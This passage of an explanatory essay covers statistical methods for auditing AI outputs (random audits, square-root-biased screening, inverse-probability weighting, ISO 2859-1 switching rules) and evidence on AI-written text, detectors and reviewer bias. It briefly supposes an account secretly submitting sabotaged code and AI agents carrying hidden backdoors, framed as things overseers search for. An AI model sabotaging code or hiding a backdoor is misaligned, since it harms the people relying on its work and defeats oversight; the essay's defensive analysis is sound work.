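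A single fault wouldn't be enough, because even at A's normal rate she has a one-in-three chance of finding at least one in 50 readings. Rare faults take many readings to measure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. To reach a 90% chance, an auditor needs 9 audits if a quarter of the items would fail, 22 if a tenth would, and 45 if a twentieth would. The general formula is

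n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up, where D is the chance of finding a failure that the auditor wants and f is the chance that any one audit finds one. For source A at its usual 1%, with a reader who catches 80% of faults, f is 0.8% and n is 287. At ten readings a day that takes about a month.

Bodkin and colleagues consider a different kind of audit, in which independent auditors question an AI company's staff to see whether they understand the AI-written work they approved. The same arithmetic applies, and they too advise using risk signals to find failures sooner when failures are rare, while picking some audits at random to follow the trend.

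Audits make the overseer miss 0.72 more faults a day, and whether learning that A has got worse justifies this depends on what she can do about it. If she can only move her 50 readings around, the news doesn't help in this case, because A and B now have the same fault rate and she catches 4 faults a day wherever she reads. The news is much more useful if she can stop A's outputs from going into use or make its developer undo the update. Suppose she would learn about the problem from complaints after 30 days without audits, but after five days with them. She then avoids 81 extra faults a day for 25 days, or about 2,000 faults. This makes up for the faults missed because of the audits if A gets worse in this way once every seven years or so. AI companies update their models far more often than that, although not every update makes a model worse.

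The reviewer has to choose the ten outputs at random. If she picks the outputs from A that look oddest, she may catch more faults, but she can't tell whether A has got worse or she has got better at spotting odd outputs. Producers also find it harder to prepare for a random choice. Lohr (2026) explains in *Random Selection and Democracy in Athens and Asimov* that the ancient Athenians picked juries by lot on the morning of a trial, so defendants didn't know in advance whom to bribe.

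### Checking the same suspect more than once

In one kind of search, a source that is 100 times as likely to be bad should get ten times as many checks. William Press showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (PNAS, 2009) that checking in proportion to suspicion, which would give that source 100 times as many checks, works no better in such a search than ignoring suspicion altogether.

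Press was thinking of airport security. One person in a large population is a wrongdoer, and screeners have an estimate of how likely each person is to be the wrongdoer. They keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may stop the same innocent traveler repeatedly. They recognize the wrongdoer as soon as they screen that person.

Let pᵢ be the probability that person i is the wrongdoer, and let qᵢ be the share of checks that fall on person i. If i is the wrongdoer, it takes 1/qᵢ checks on average to reach them, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a particular number on a die. Nobody knows who the wrongdoer is, so the expected number of checks is an average over everyone:

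T = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

The shares must add up to 1, so more checks for one person mean fewer for someone else. A small increase in qᵢ lowers T at the rate pᵢ/qᵢ². If this rate were higher for one person than for another, the screeners could find the wrongdoer sooner by moving some checks to the first person from the second. At the best split, the rate must therefore be the same for everyone:

pᵢ/qᵢ² = constant, so qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ

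If the screeners check people in proportion to suspicion, qᵢ = pᵢ, so every term in the sum is 1 and T equals N, the number of people. If they check everyone equally, qᵢ = 1/N, and T is again N. Press bases his claim that profiling does no better than uniform random screening on this result. His university, UT Austin, publicized the claim in *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010).

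For an AI example, suppose one of 101 accounts is secretly sending sabotaged code. One account has a 50% chance of being the saboteur, and each of the other 100 has a 0.5% chance.

| How the reviewer chooses accounts | Share of checks on the main suspect | Average checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to suspicion | 50% | 101 |
| All equally | 1% | 101 |
| By the square root of suspicion | 9% | about 61 |
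| Most suspicious first, no repeats | one check, at the start | about 26 |

If one account carries half the total suspicion, a reviewer who checks in proportion to suspicion spends half her time on it. If that account is innocent, every check after the first is wasted. Checking in proportion to the square root of suspicion wastes fewer checks, but keeping a record of which accounts she has cleared would work much better.

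The rule therefore applies only when the same suspect comes up repeatedly and the checkers don't remember earlier checks. The blog post *The mathematics of profiling* (2012) argues that it doesn't even fit the search for airplane hijackers, because a hijacker needs to get through security only once. Screeners should then treat each ticket, rather than each person, as the thing to search. Since they check each ticket once, no search is redundant, and they should start with the most suspicious tickets.

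AI outputs are usually like tickets, in that each one is new and reading it doesn't repeat an earlier reading from the same source. If the overseer in the main example mistakenly applied the square-root rule, she would be about three times as likely to read any given output from B as one from A. She would read about 13 outputs from B and 37 from A and catch 1.3 faults a day instead of 4.

The square-root rule fits better when the fault belongs to the source itself. For example, an AI agent might have a backdoor, a hidden flaw that shows up only in rare circumstances. Several teams might test the same few hundred agents without sharing results, and each test may miss the flaw. The blog post *Sqrt-biased sampling* extends the derivation to this case. If source i is the culprit and each test of it reveals the flaw with probability sᵢ, the best share of tests for that source is proportional to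 √(pᵢ/sᵢ). A source whose flaw would show up in a quarter of tests should therefore get twice as many tests as an equally suspicious source whose flaw would always show up.

This looks like the opposite of the overseer's ranking, which gives lower priority to faults that are hard to catch, but the overseer and the teams have different goals. The overseer wants to prevent as much harm as she can today and will never finish the pile, so she spends her time where reading works best. The teams will keep testing until they find the culprit, and they can expect to need more tests if the flaw is hard to see.

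A shared log is still better when the teams can keep one. But it helps less when tests often miss the flaw, because even the best ordered search then has to go back to the same suspects, as Press found. All these methods also depend on accurate estimates of suspicion, as Scientific American's *Face Value* notes about Press's rule.

### Estimating the fault rate from an uneven sample

An overseer who reads mostly suspicious outputs will overestimate the overall fault rate if she treats them as a representative sample. Suppose she reads 40 outputs from B and 10 from A, and assume for now that she never misses a fault. On average she finds 4 faults in B's outputs and 0.1 in A's, or 4.1 in 50. That is a fault rate of 8.2%, more than four times the true rate of 1.9%.

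She can correct this by weighting each output by the inverse of its chance of being chosen. An output from B had a 40 in 100 chance, so each one she reads stands for 2.5 outputs. An output from A had a 10 in 900 chance, so each one stands for 90. Her estimate is then 4 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 90 = 19 faults a day, which is correct.

This works for any set of known chances. If output i has a chance πᵢ of being read, the estimated total is

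estimated faults = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers the outputs she reads, and yᵢ is 1 if output i is faulty and 0 if it is sound. A faulty output adds 1/πᵢ to the total with probability πᵢ, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It fails if some outputs have no chance of being read, since nothing in the sample can then stand for them. An overseer who reads only B can't estimate A's fault rate with any weights.

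The weights don't correct for faults that the reader misses. If she catches 80% of the faults in what she reads, her estimate will average 15.2 faults a day, and she has to divide by 0.8 to get back to 19. To know what share she catches, she needs another check on her reading, such as a second reader or outputs with planted faults.

An unbiased estimate can also be far off on any given day. Even if she catches every fault in what she reads, nine days out of ten she finds none in the ten outputs she reads from A and estimates that A made none. On most of the remaining days she finds one and estimates 90. Her estimates are right on average, but she needs to combine many days of them to get a useful figure. After 30 days she has read 300 of A's outputs, and her estimate of a 1% fault rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

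*Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on correcting measurement errors with audits, also warns that small chances of selection lead to large weights and unstable results. It leaves open what to do when nobody knows the chances, for example because experts picked the items using their own judgment. An overseer can avoid this problem by choosing items at random and recording each item's chance of selection before she reads anything.

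The US tax authority, the IRS, has long had to balance these aims. Each year it audits about 15,000 tax returns picked at random within groups to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and it separately audits suspicious returns to collect unpaid tax. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to see if one set of audits could do both jobs. They used the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing returns.

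Always auditing the tax returns that a model predicted would bring in the most money did well on revenue but gave badly biased estimates of unpaid tax. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias but wasn't guaranteed to remove it. Henderson and colleagues then grouped returns by predicted revenue, gave the groups with higher predictions a greater chance of selection, and chose at random within each group. Because they knew each return's chance of selection, they could weight the audited returns by the inverse of that chance to get an unbiased estimate. This method brought in about as much money as the others, but its estimates varied more.

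An AI overseer could do the same by giving every output some chance of being read and suspicious outputs a greater chance. She would then learn about A's fault rate while catching faults. She also has an advantage over the IRS, because its random audits put honest taxpayers through a long examination, while reading a sound piece of AI-written code mainly takes up her own time.

### Loosening and tightening inspection

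Manufacturers have faced a version of this problem for decades. A company that buys thousands of screws can't measure each one, so it inspects a random sample from each batch and accepts or refuses the whole batch based on what it finds, a method called acceptance sampling. Suppose an inspector checks 50 items from each batch and accepts the batch if she finds at most one defective item. If she makes no mistakes, she accepts 91% of batches in which 1% of the items are defective, but only 3% of batches in which 10% are.

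A small sample is much more useful when the overseer can refuse the whole batch. She catches almost no faults directly by reading ten of A's outputs, but if she can hold back all of A's outputs when the sample looks bad, reading those ten also protects against faults in the other 890.

The main international standard for this method, ISO 2859-1, goes back to an American military standard. Inspectors using it change how strictly they check a supplier according to the supplier's record. NIST, the US standards agency, advises starting with normal inspection, so a new supplier has to earn lighter checks. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart that predates the latest edition, sets out what happens next:

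| Current inspection | Change | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | to tightened | the inspector refuses 2 batches out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | to normal | the inspector accepts 5 batches in a row |
| Normal | to reduced | the supplier's score for good batches reaches 30 |
| Reduced | to normal | the inspector refuses 1 batch |
| Tightened | stop accepting on samples | the inspector refuses 5 batches |

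A supplier earns reduced inspection slowly and loses it after one bad batch. This suits a buyer who loses more from a run of bad batches than from a few unnecessary checks.

The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a further step for suppliers with consistently good records, in which inspectors can skip whole batches and choose at random which ones to check. A software team does something similar when it lets most of a trusted AI system's routine changes through unread. But the inspectors still check some batches, and a supplier has to qualify first.

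This approach can be used outside factories. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Procedure for Inspection by Attributes* (2000) reproduces the previous edition of ISO 2859-1, whose scope includes data, records and administrative procedures. Vandenbemden adds in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* that "supplier" in the new switching rules also covers a company's own departments when they pass work from one process to another. An AI agent that hands code to a company's engineers would fit that description.

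The scope also describes the aim of using the "economic and psychological pressure" of refused batches to push suppliers to keep quality up. Whether this works depends on how the producer responds, and an AI system may respond differently from a screw factory.

The method works best when a supplier's batches are similar, but a day's output from an AI system can include both spelling fixes and changes to a payment system. A low overall fault rate may then hide a high rate among the payment changes. An overseer can address this by keeping a separate record for each kind of task, although each record then takes longer to build.

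The standard covers a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, and inspectors must apply it separately to each process. A new version of an AI model is arguably a new process, even if it has the same name and its work arrives through the same account. On that reading, source A should go back to normal inspection after every major update. If its developer updates it every few weeks, it may never build up a long enough record to qualify for lighter inspection.

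## Does good writing still show that the work behind it is good?

When a source has no useful track record, a reviewer may have little to go on except the text. Before AI, good writing was a reasonable quick signal that the work was good. Someone who took the trouble to write a clear bug report had probably also reproduced the bug. An AI model can now write a clear report in seconds, even if nobody has run the program.

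### Why effort used to mean something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that employers could sensibly pay people with degrees more even if students learned nothing useful at university. If a degree is easier for able people to get, it may be worth the effort only for them, so employers can use it to identify them. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice about getting one, and employers would learn nothing from it.

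The same reasoning applies to a written job application. Suppose a carefully tailored application improves a programmer's chances enough to be worth three hours of work. A good programmer quickly sees what the job involves and can write one in an hour, while a bad programmer needs five hours. The good programmer writes one and the bad programmer doesn't bother, so the employer can tell them apart. In general, a signal separates the two groups if

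cost to good applicants < reward < cost to bad applicants

Now suppose AI lets the good programmer write the application in five minutes and the bad programmer in ten. The bad programmer still takes twice as long, but ten minutes is far less than three hours, so both apply.

Employers lose the signal gradually as AI spreads. If 30% of applicants are good programmers and only they tailor their applications, every tailored application comes from a good programmer. Once a quarter of the bad programmers use AI to tailor theirs, the chance that a tailored application comes from a good programmer falls to 63%. It falls to 46% when half of them do, and to 30% when all of them do, which is the same as for an applicant picked at random.

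In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an episode of their podcast on the economics of AI, Benzell and Fradkin compare this to a tribe that admits people who have killed a lion. Once the tribe gets guns, killing a lion no longer proves anything. Their guest, the Columbia economist Bo Cowgill, points out that signals lost value this way before AI. For example, paid tutoring may have made American college entrance tests a worse guide to ability.

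### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used the site's records to test whether these proposals worked as Spence's theory predicts. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications to those jobs. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own one-click tool for drafting proposals.

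To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score proposals from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the description, and four were about general qualities such as clear English. The job-specific questions counted double, and a proposal got no credit for them if it was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a person's as two people's scores were to each other.

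Before ChatGPT, workers took about a minute and a half on average to read a job description and apply. But when the same worker spent longer, the proposal usually scored higher, and workers who spent longer were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Employers seem to have understood this, since a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67, when the average price was about $150.

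For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85, or $10.82 in another version of the analysis. The value fell by about half, but this understates the change because AI had also spread out the scores, making a standard deviation larger. By the same estimates, one point on the 18-point scale was worth about $9 before ChatGPT and between $2.40 and $3.30 afterward.

A worker who used the site's drafting tool and applied within about a minute typically scored 11. Before ChatGPT, a worker who took a minute typically scored 5.5. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower, perhaps because workers spent the time changing a draft that already matched the job description closely. A high score also no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully. Employers also had more applications to sort, with the average job attracting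 63, up from 29.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers' other visible features, such as their reputation on the site, were a poor substitute for the proposals because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

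The simulation is more extreme than what happened on the site, where employers still gave tailored proposals some weight. Its estimates of workers' ability also come from the model itself, because nobody tested the workers separately. Employers in the simulation ended up no worse off overall, because a 5% fall in average wages made up for the weaker hires. A journal editor would get no similar saving, because a weak paper takes as much work to review as a strong one.

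### When AI makes experts easier to spot

AI could also make writing a better signal if it helps experts more than novices. Suppose an expert's pitch would score 7 out of 10 without AI and a novice's would score 4. If AI adds three points to the expert's pitch and one to the novice's, the gap grows from three points to five. If it adds one point to the expert's and three to the novice's, the gap shrinks to one.

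Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, turn this into a condition for when AI helps a reader. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's expertise x, the improvement g that AI gives the pitch, and some random noise. The sender's effort also counts, but everyone makes the same effort, so the reader can subtract it. Without AI, the share of the differences in expertise that a reader can infer from the pitch is

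Var(x) / [Var(x) + Var(noise)]

where Var stands for variance, a measure of how much something differs from one sender to the next. With AI, the share becomes

[Var(x) + C]² / {Var(x) × [Var(x) + Var(g) + 2C + Var(noise)]}

Here C is the covariance between expertise and the improvement from AI, which is positive if experts gain more and negative if novices do. If all three variances are 1, a reader can infer 50% of the differences without AI. The table shows how much a reader can infer with AI.

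| Who gains more from AI | C | Share the reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | −0.5 | 13% |
| Neither | 0 | 33% |
| Experts, slightly | 0.37 | 50% |
| Experts | 0.5 | 56% |

Even when how much AI improves a pitch is unrelated to the writer's expertise, the reader does worse, because some people gain more than others and the reader can't tell who. If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, the reader could allow for it and would do no worse.

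Cowgill and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches and 801 who judged them. Half the pitches were for jobs in data science or management consulting, and half for new businesses in retail or education. Each writer wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. The judges, who had experience of hiring or investing, estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. They knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT.

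ChatGPT made the pitches slightly better on average and much more alike. Judges became worse at telling which writers were experts, and their errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. Their average estimate of the share of experts was 45% with or without ChatGPT. They would also pay slightly more for a background check or market research, $39.37 instead of $37.27.

The judges were bad at this even without ChatGPT. The squared gap between their estimates and the truth averaged 0.30, and it rose to 0.31 with ChatGPT. Half the writers were experts, so a judge who answered "50%" every time would have done better, scoring 0.25. In this experiment, AI slightly weakened a signal that the judges already used badly. Fradkin objected on the podcast that people earning $12 an hour weren't real experts, and Cowgill agreed that the study was a proof of concept.

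For writers from countries where English isn't the main language, ChatGPT made the judges more accurate, so polish from AI may not always hide differences in skill. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has worked in education can guide ChatGPT because they know the English names of the field's software and methods, while a newcomer with weak English can't. Cowgill also suggested that AI makes people look alike partly because good candidates already reach the maximum score on many tests. A task with no obvious upper limit, such as an open-ended data analysis, might let experts use AI to pull further ahead.

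### Complex prose in research papers

Studies of AI and academic writing often use a formula called Flesch Reading Ease:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 65, while one with 25 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores about 12. Researchers disagree about what a low score means. Cowgill and colleagues treat it as a sign of a more sophisticated pitch. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, call low-scoring prose complex, while Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, call it worse writing. The score can't show which interpretation is right, because the formula only counts words, sentences and syllables.

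Kusumegi and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints posted to three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. They identified probable AI help by comparing the words in each abstract with those in older abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. Among preprints since 2023 with no sign of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but the opposite was true among preprints with signs of AI. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal.

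One possible explanation is that, before AI, people who wrote long, technical sentences usually knew their subject well. AI models produce such sentences by default, so the AI-assisted papers with the most complex writing may be the ones whose authors revised least. The study doesn't test this, and it can't show that AI caused the reversal. Publication by June 2024 is also a rough measure of quality, because a good paper from early 2024 might still have been under review.

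Editors would find the reversal hard to use in triage. An editor who knows a paper is AI-assisted could treat complex prose as a bad sign, but an editor who can't tell sees both patterns mixed together, and they may cancel out. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may judge papers by their authors' reputations and institutions instead.

Their data also predate today's much more capable models. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), a more recent article, is more favorable to AI. It analyzes 69,209 articles in health informatics and concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality work. But these articles had already been published, so reviewers may have rejected much of the weak AI-assisted work. A study of what editors face would have to include everything that authors submit.

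### One journal's submissions

Gartenberg and colleagues did this for *Organization Science*, the management journal they help edit. They used the AI-text detector Pangram to score the abstracts of 6,957 first submissions received between January 2021 and February 2026. Pangram's maker gave them research credits and technical support. Submissions had risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release, and almost all of the increase came from papers with signs of AI writing.

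The score runs from 0% to 100%. For a short text like an abstract, it combines how much AI writing the detector finds with how confident the detector is, so it isn't simply the share that AI wrote. Gartenberg and colleagues also scored the full text of 230 papers. High scores for abstracts usually went with high scores for the rest of the paper, but there were many exceptions, including papers with low-scoring abstracts and high-scoring main text.

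The journal received 4,715 of the papers after ChatGPT came out. The table shows how many its editors rejected without sending to reviewers and how many they invited authors to revise, a step usually required for publication.

| AI score | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 329 (11.9%) |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 101 (13.1%) |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 40 (5.6%) |
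| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 15 (3.2%) |

Light use of AI doesn't seem to have hurt, since the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Above 30%, the prospects were much worse.

An editor with too many submissions could use these scores to discard some papers unread. The next table shows what each cutoff would have saved and lost.

| Discard unread if the score is | Submissions avoided | Papers kept from reviewers | Invitations lost |
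|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 10% | 6% | 15 of 485 (3%) |
| Above 30% | 25% | 18% | 55 of 485 (11%) |
| Above 15% | 42% | 37% | 156 of 485 (32%) |

Excluding papers in the strictest band would have avoided 32 submissions for every invitation lost. But the editors were already rejecting most of those papers after a quick look, so the rule would have saved reviewers less work than that ratio suggests. Setting the cutoff at 15% would be a mistake, because papers in the 15–30% band did at least as well as those below it.

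The 3.2% may rise, because 46 of the 144 papers in the top band that went to reviewers were still awaiting a rejection or an invitation. If those papers receive invitations at the same rate as the ones already decided, there will be about seven more invitations, and the figure will be 4.7%. The table also averages over more than three years in which AI models improved greatly. Gartenberg and colleagues caution that the signal may change as models get better at writing. They advise against rejecting papers automatically based on their AI scores, and would use the scores to decide which papers need a closer look before going to reviewers.

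The editors' decisions are also an imperfect measure of quality. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors probably didn't recognize the AI writing and were judging the papers' ideas. But if some editors disliked the style, the low invitation rate would partly reflect their taste, and using it to justify discarding AI-written papers would be circular.

Readability itself mattered little. With other factors held constant, a paper whose abstract was one standard deviation easier to read was only about two percentage points less likely to be rejected without review. A paper with an AI score of 100% was 19 points more likely to be rejected without review than one with a score of 0%. The editors were evidently responding to something other than long words and sentences.

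### The paper or the author?

The AI score might predict rejection because AI makes papers worse, or because heavy users tend to write weaker papers anyway. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author with high and low AI scores, the score no longer had a statistically significant effect on the decision. So the score seems to partly reflect who the author is, and an editor who already knows how an author's earlier papers fared may learn little more from the score.

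This doesn't prove that AI use has no effect of its own. Probably only a minority of authors submitted several papers with very different scores, so a modest effect could be hard to detect. Authors may also turn to AI when a paper is already in trouble. But the result means an author shouldn't expect a better decision just from writing the same paper without AI.

A stand-in can also quickly stop working. If strong authors start to use AI as heavily as weak ones, the score will become less predictive even if AI writing stays the same. Random audits of high-scoring papers would show whether this has happened.

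The AI score is also related to where authors work. With the AI score and readability held constant, papers were 32 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review if every author worked at an institution in a country where English isn't the main language. When Gartenberg and colleagues accounted for this, the effect of the AI score fell from 27 points to 19, so about 30% of what had looked like an effect of AI reflected where the authors worked.

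The two disadvantages add up. The estimates imply that, among papers with no AI writing, editors rejected without review about 60% of those from the non-English-speaking countries and 28% of those from other teams. For papers from the non-English-speaking countries with an AI score of 100%, the figure was 79%. AI didn't change the disadvantage of coming from those countries at this stage. Many of these authors presumably used it to improve their English, but it didn't help their papers get past the editor.

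The 32-point difference doesn't show that editors were prejudiced. It could come from the papers' topics, theories or methods as well as their English, and some researchers at these institutions are native speakers. But whatever the reason, an editor who discards papers with high AI scores will discard more work from these countries.

Incentives help explain who submits AI-written papers. Gartenberg and colleagues identified business schools that had sharply increased their output in certain journals after a ranking began to count those publications in 2005. After ChatGPT, submissions from these schools rose more than those from similar schools, and all the extra papers had AI scores above 15%.

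Reviewers use AI too. By early 2026, more than 30% of the journal's reviews showed some sign of AI use. AI-written reviews were harder to read than other reviews, including those by the same reviewer, and covered theory more and data less. They had no detectable effect on decisions, possibly because editors ignored them. To handle the extra work, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to 11 and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60.

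### How often are AI-text detectors wrong?

A detector can make very few mistakes and still be wrong about many of the texts it flags. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers, and a detector flags 98% of those that AI wrote. The table shows what share of its flags would be false, depending on how many papers AI wrote and how often the detector flags a human-written paper.

| Papers written by AI | False flags if it wrongly flags 1 in 100 | False flags if it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 |
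|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |

In the bottom left cell, the detector correctly flags 98 of the 100 AI-written papers and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 others. An editor would be wrong to accuse those authors based on the flag alone, even though the detector is right about 99% of all papers.

Pangram appears closer to the right-hand column. The company reports that its detector wrongly flags about one human-written text in 10,000. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, who found a rate below one in 1,000. In that test, Pangram missed 0.5% to 4% of AI-written texts.

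In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five AI-text detectors, including Pangram, on peer reviews. They used real reviews from 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and versions that AI models had written or polished. Pangram flagged none of the human-written reviews and caught about 98% of those that AI had written from scratch. The human-written reviews may have been in Pangram's training data, in which case it could wrongly flag more reviews that it hasn't seen before. The best free detector, Fast-DetectGPT, caught only about 70% of the AI-written reviews.

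Pangram did worse when people and AI had both contributed. When a model had only polished a human-written review, Pangram called it fully AI-written 3.1% of the time, ranging from 0.5% when GPT-5 did the polishing to 5.5% when Qwen-3-30B did. When a model had expanded a reviewer's main points into a full review, Pangram called the result fully AI-written more than 90% of the time. So Saha and colleagues doubt the company's claim that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, since many of those may have started with a person's own assessment.

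Many conferences allow reviewers to polish their reviews with AI but not to generate them. Saha and colleagues conclude that no current detector can enforce this rule fairly. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If all of them had been polished with AI, a detector that mistook 3% of polished reviews for generated ones would lead to about 2,250 false accusations. If a third had been polished, there would still be about 750.

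The error rate may be much lower for a whole paper than for a review. In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers rejected 178 submissions for heavy AI use, based on how many passages Pangram had flagged in each paper. If a polished passage has a 3% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, Pangram would almost never flag half of a paper's 20 passages by mistake. But the errors may not be independent, because something about an author's style could trigger the detector repeatedly. Saha and colleagues' reviews are too short to show how often this happens.

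### When a correct flag is not enough

Even a perfect detector wouldn't show who did the thinking. Jessica Hullman, in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, imagines three types of author. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors let AI do most of the thinking and the writing. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. An editor wants to reject only type B, but a detector flags B and C alike. If it makes almost no mistakes about type A, the chance that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is about

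share of B / (share of B + share of C)

If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, the chance that a flagged paper comes from type B is two-thirds. Suppose that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting through an unacceptable one. The editor should then reject a flagged paper only if that chance is more than two-thirds, so this case is exactly at the threshold. If type C rises to 25% and type A falls by the same amount, the chance drops to 62%, and the editor should not reject on the flag alone.

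Hullman made these shares up, and nobody seems to have good estimates of the real ones. She still thinks that, for now, the flood of doubtful AI-written papers threatens science more than discouraging people from writing with AI does. The *Organization Science* results give her view some support, because most high-scoring papers there did badly. But they also show that the answer depends on the submissions each journal gets, which a better detector can't change.

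### Are detectors unfair to non-native writers?

Some earlier research found that AI-text detectors wrongly flagged human-written text more often when the writer was a non-native English speaker. Gartenberg and colleagues checked Pangram for this bias using abstracts from before ChatGPT, when any sign of AI had to be a mistake. Almost all got low scores, wherever their authors worked. This is good evidence that Pangram avoids the bias in management abstracts, but those who submit to a leading journal probably write better English than many other non-native speakers, so the result may not hold for student essays or job applications.

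A detector that treats all human-written text equally can still wrongly accuse non-native writers more often, because they have more reason to polish their work with AI. Suppose 60% of non-native writers and 20% of native writers do so, and the detector calls 3.1% of polished texts fully AI-written. It would then wrongly accuse about 1.9% of non-native writers and 0.6% of native writers of having AI write their text. Saha and colleagues also found false flags on reviews that people had written and AI had translated, but not on reviews with light grammar corrections like those Grammarly makes.

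## How does a known source change the judgement of the same text?

An editor may decide to read a paper despite suspecting that AI wrote it or never having heard of its author. If reading always corrected such first impressions, a text's source would only affect whether it gets read. Researchers test this by showing people the same text under different names, so any consistent difference in the ratings must come from the name.

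### A Nobel laureate and an unknown author

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) showed reviewers a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, naming only Smith, only Inoua or neither as the author. Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, had about 54,000 citations by December 2021, while Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42.

A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, which wasn't available online, and 534 sent in reports. Some invitations named an author, which could affect who agreed to take part, so the main comparison uses only the 313 reviewers whose invitations named nobody. If these reviewers saw an author's name, it was on the manuscript.

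| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Smith's name also raised ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Highly cited reviewers were no less affected than others.

The experiment used only one paper, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme case. About half the reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject the paper, so it was also borderline, and a name can affect reviewers' judgement most when a paper is borderline.

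Hiding names may also help unknown authors less than the table suggests. People who agreed to review the paper after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation judged it more favourably than those who first saw his name on the manuscript. When Huber and colleagues took this into account, Inoua's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage still was significant.

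### Famous names at a computer science conference

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) studied 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search and data mining. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. The study then estimated how much the names changed the odds of a favorable score, using the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of the paper's quality.

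A famous author multiplied the odds of a favorable score by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top technology company by 2.10. A paper with a 25% chance of a favorable score would therefore have a 35% chance with a famous author and 41% with an author from a top technology company. Average scores were about the same whether or not reviewers saw the names, so the names mostly changed which papers did well.

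These estimates mix several effects. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw the authors' names bid for fewer papers and favored those from top universities and companies. A reviewer who bids for a paper out of admiration for its author may be more generous than one who likes the topic. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem with their anonymous invitations. The measure of quality was also rough, since the scores of two reviewers who couldn't see the names had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, some of that difference in quality could be mistaken for an effect of their names.

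Tomkins and colleagues also describe an experiment by Peters and Ceci, who resubmitted 12 papers to the journals that had published them, using invented names and institutions. The editors and reviewers didn't recognize nine of them, and the journals rejected eight of those nine. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names, and reviewers disagree so often that the journals might have rejected many papers under those names too.

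Less striking cues can have much smaller effects. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* reviews an experiment in which clinicians rated the evidence in research abstracts 1.35 points higher on a 100-point scale when the abstracts seemed to come from a rich country. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Text labeled as AI-made

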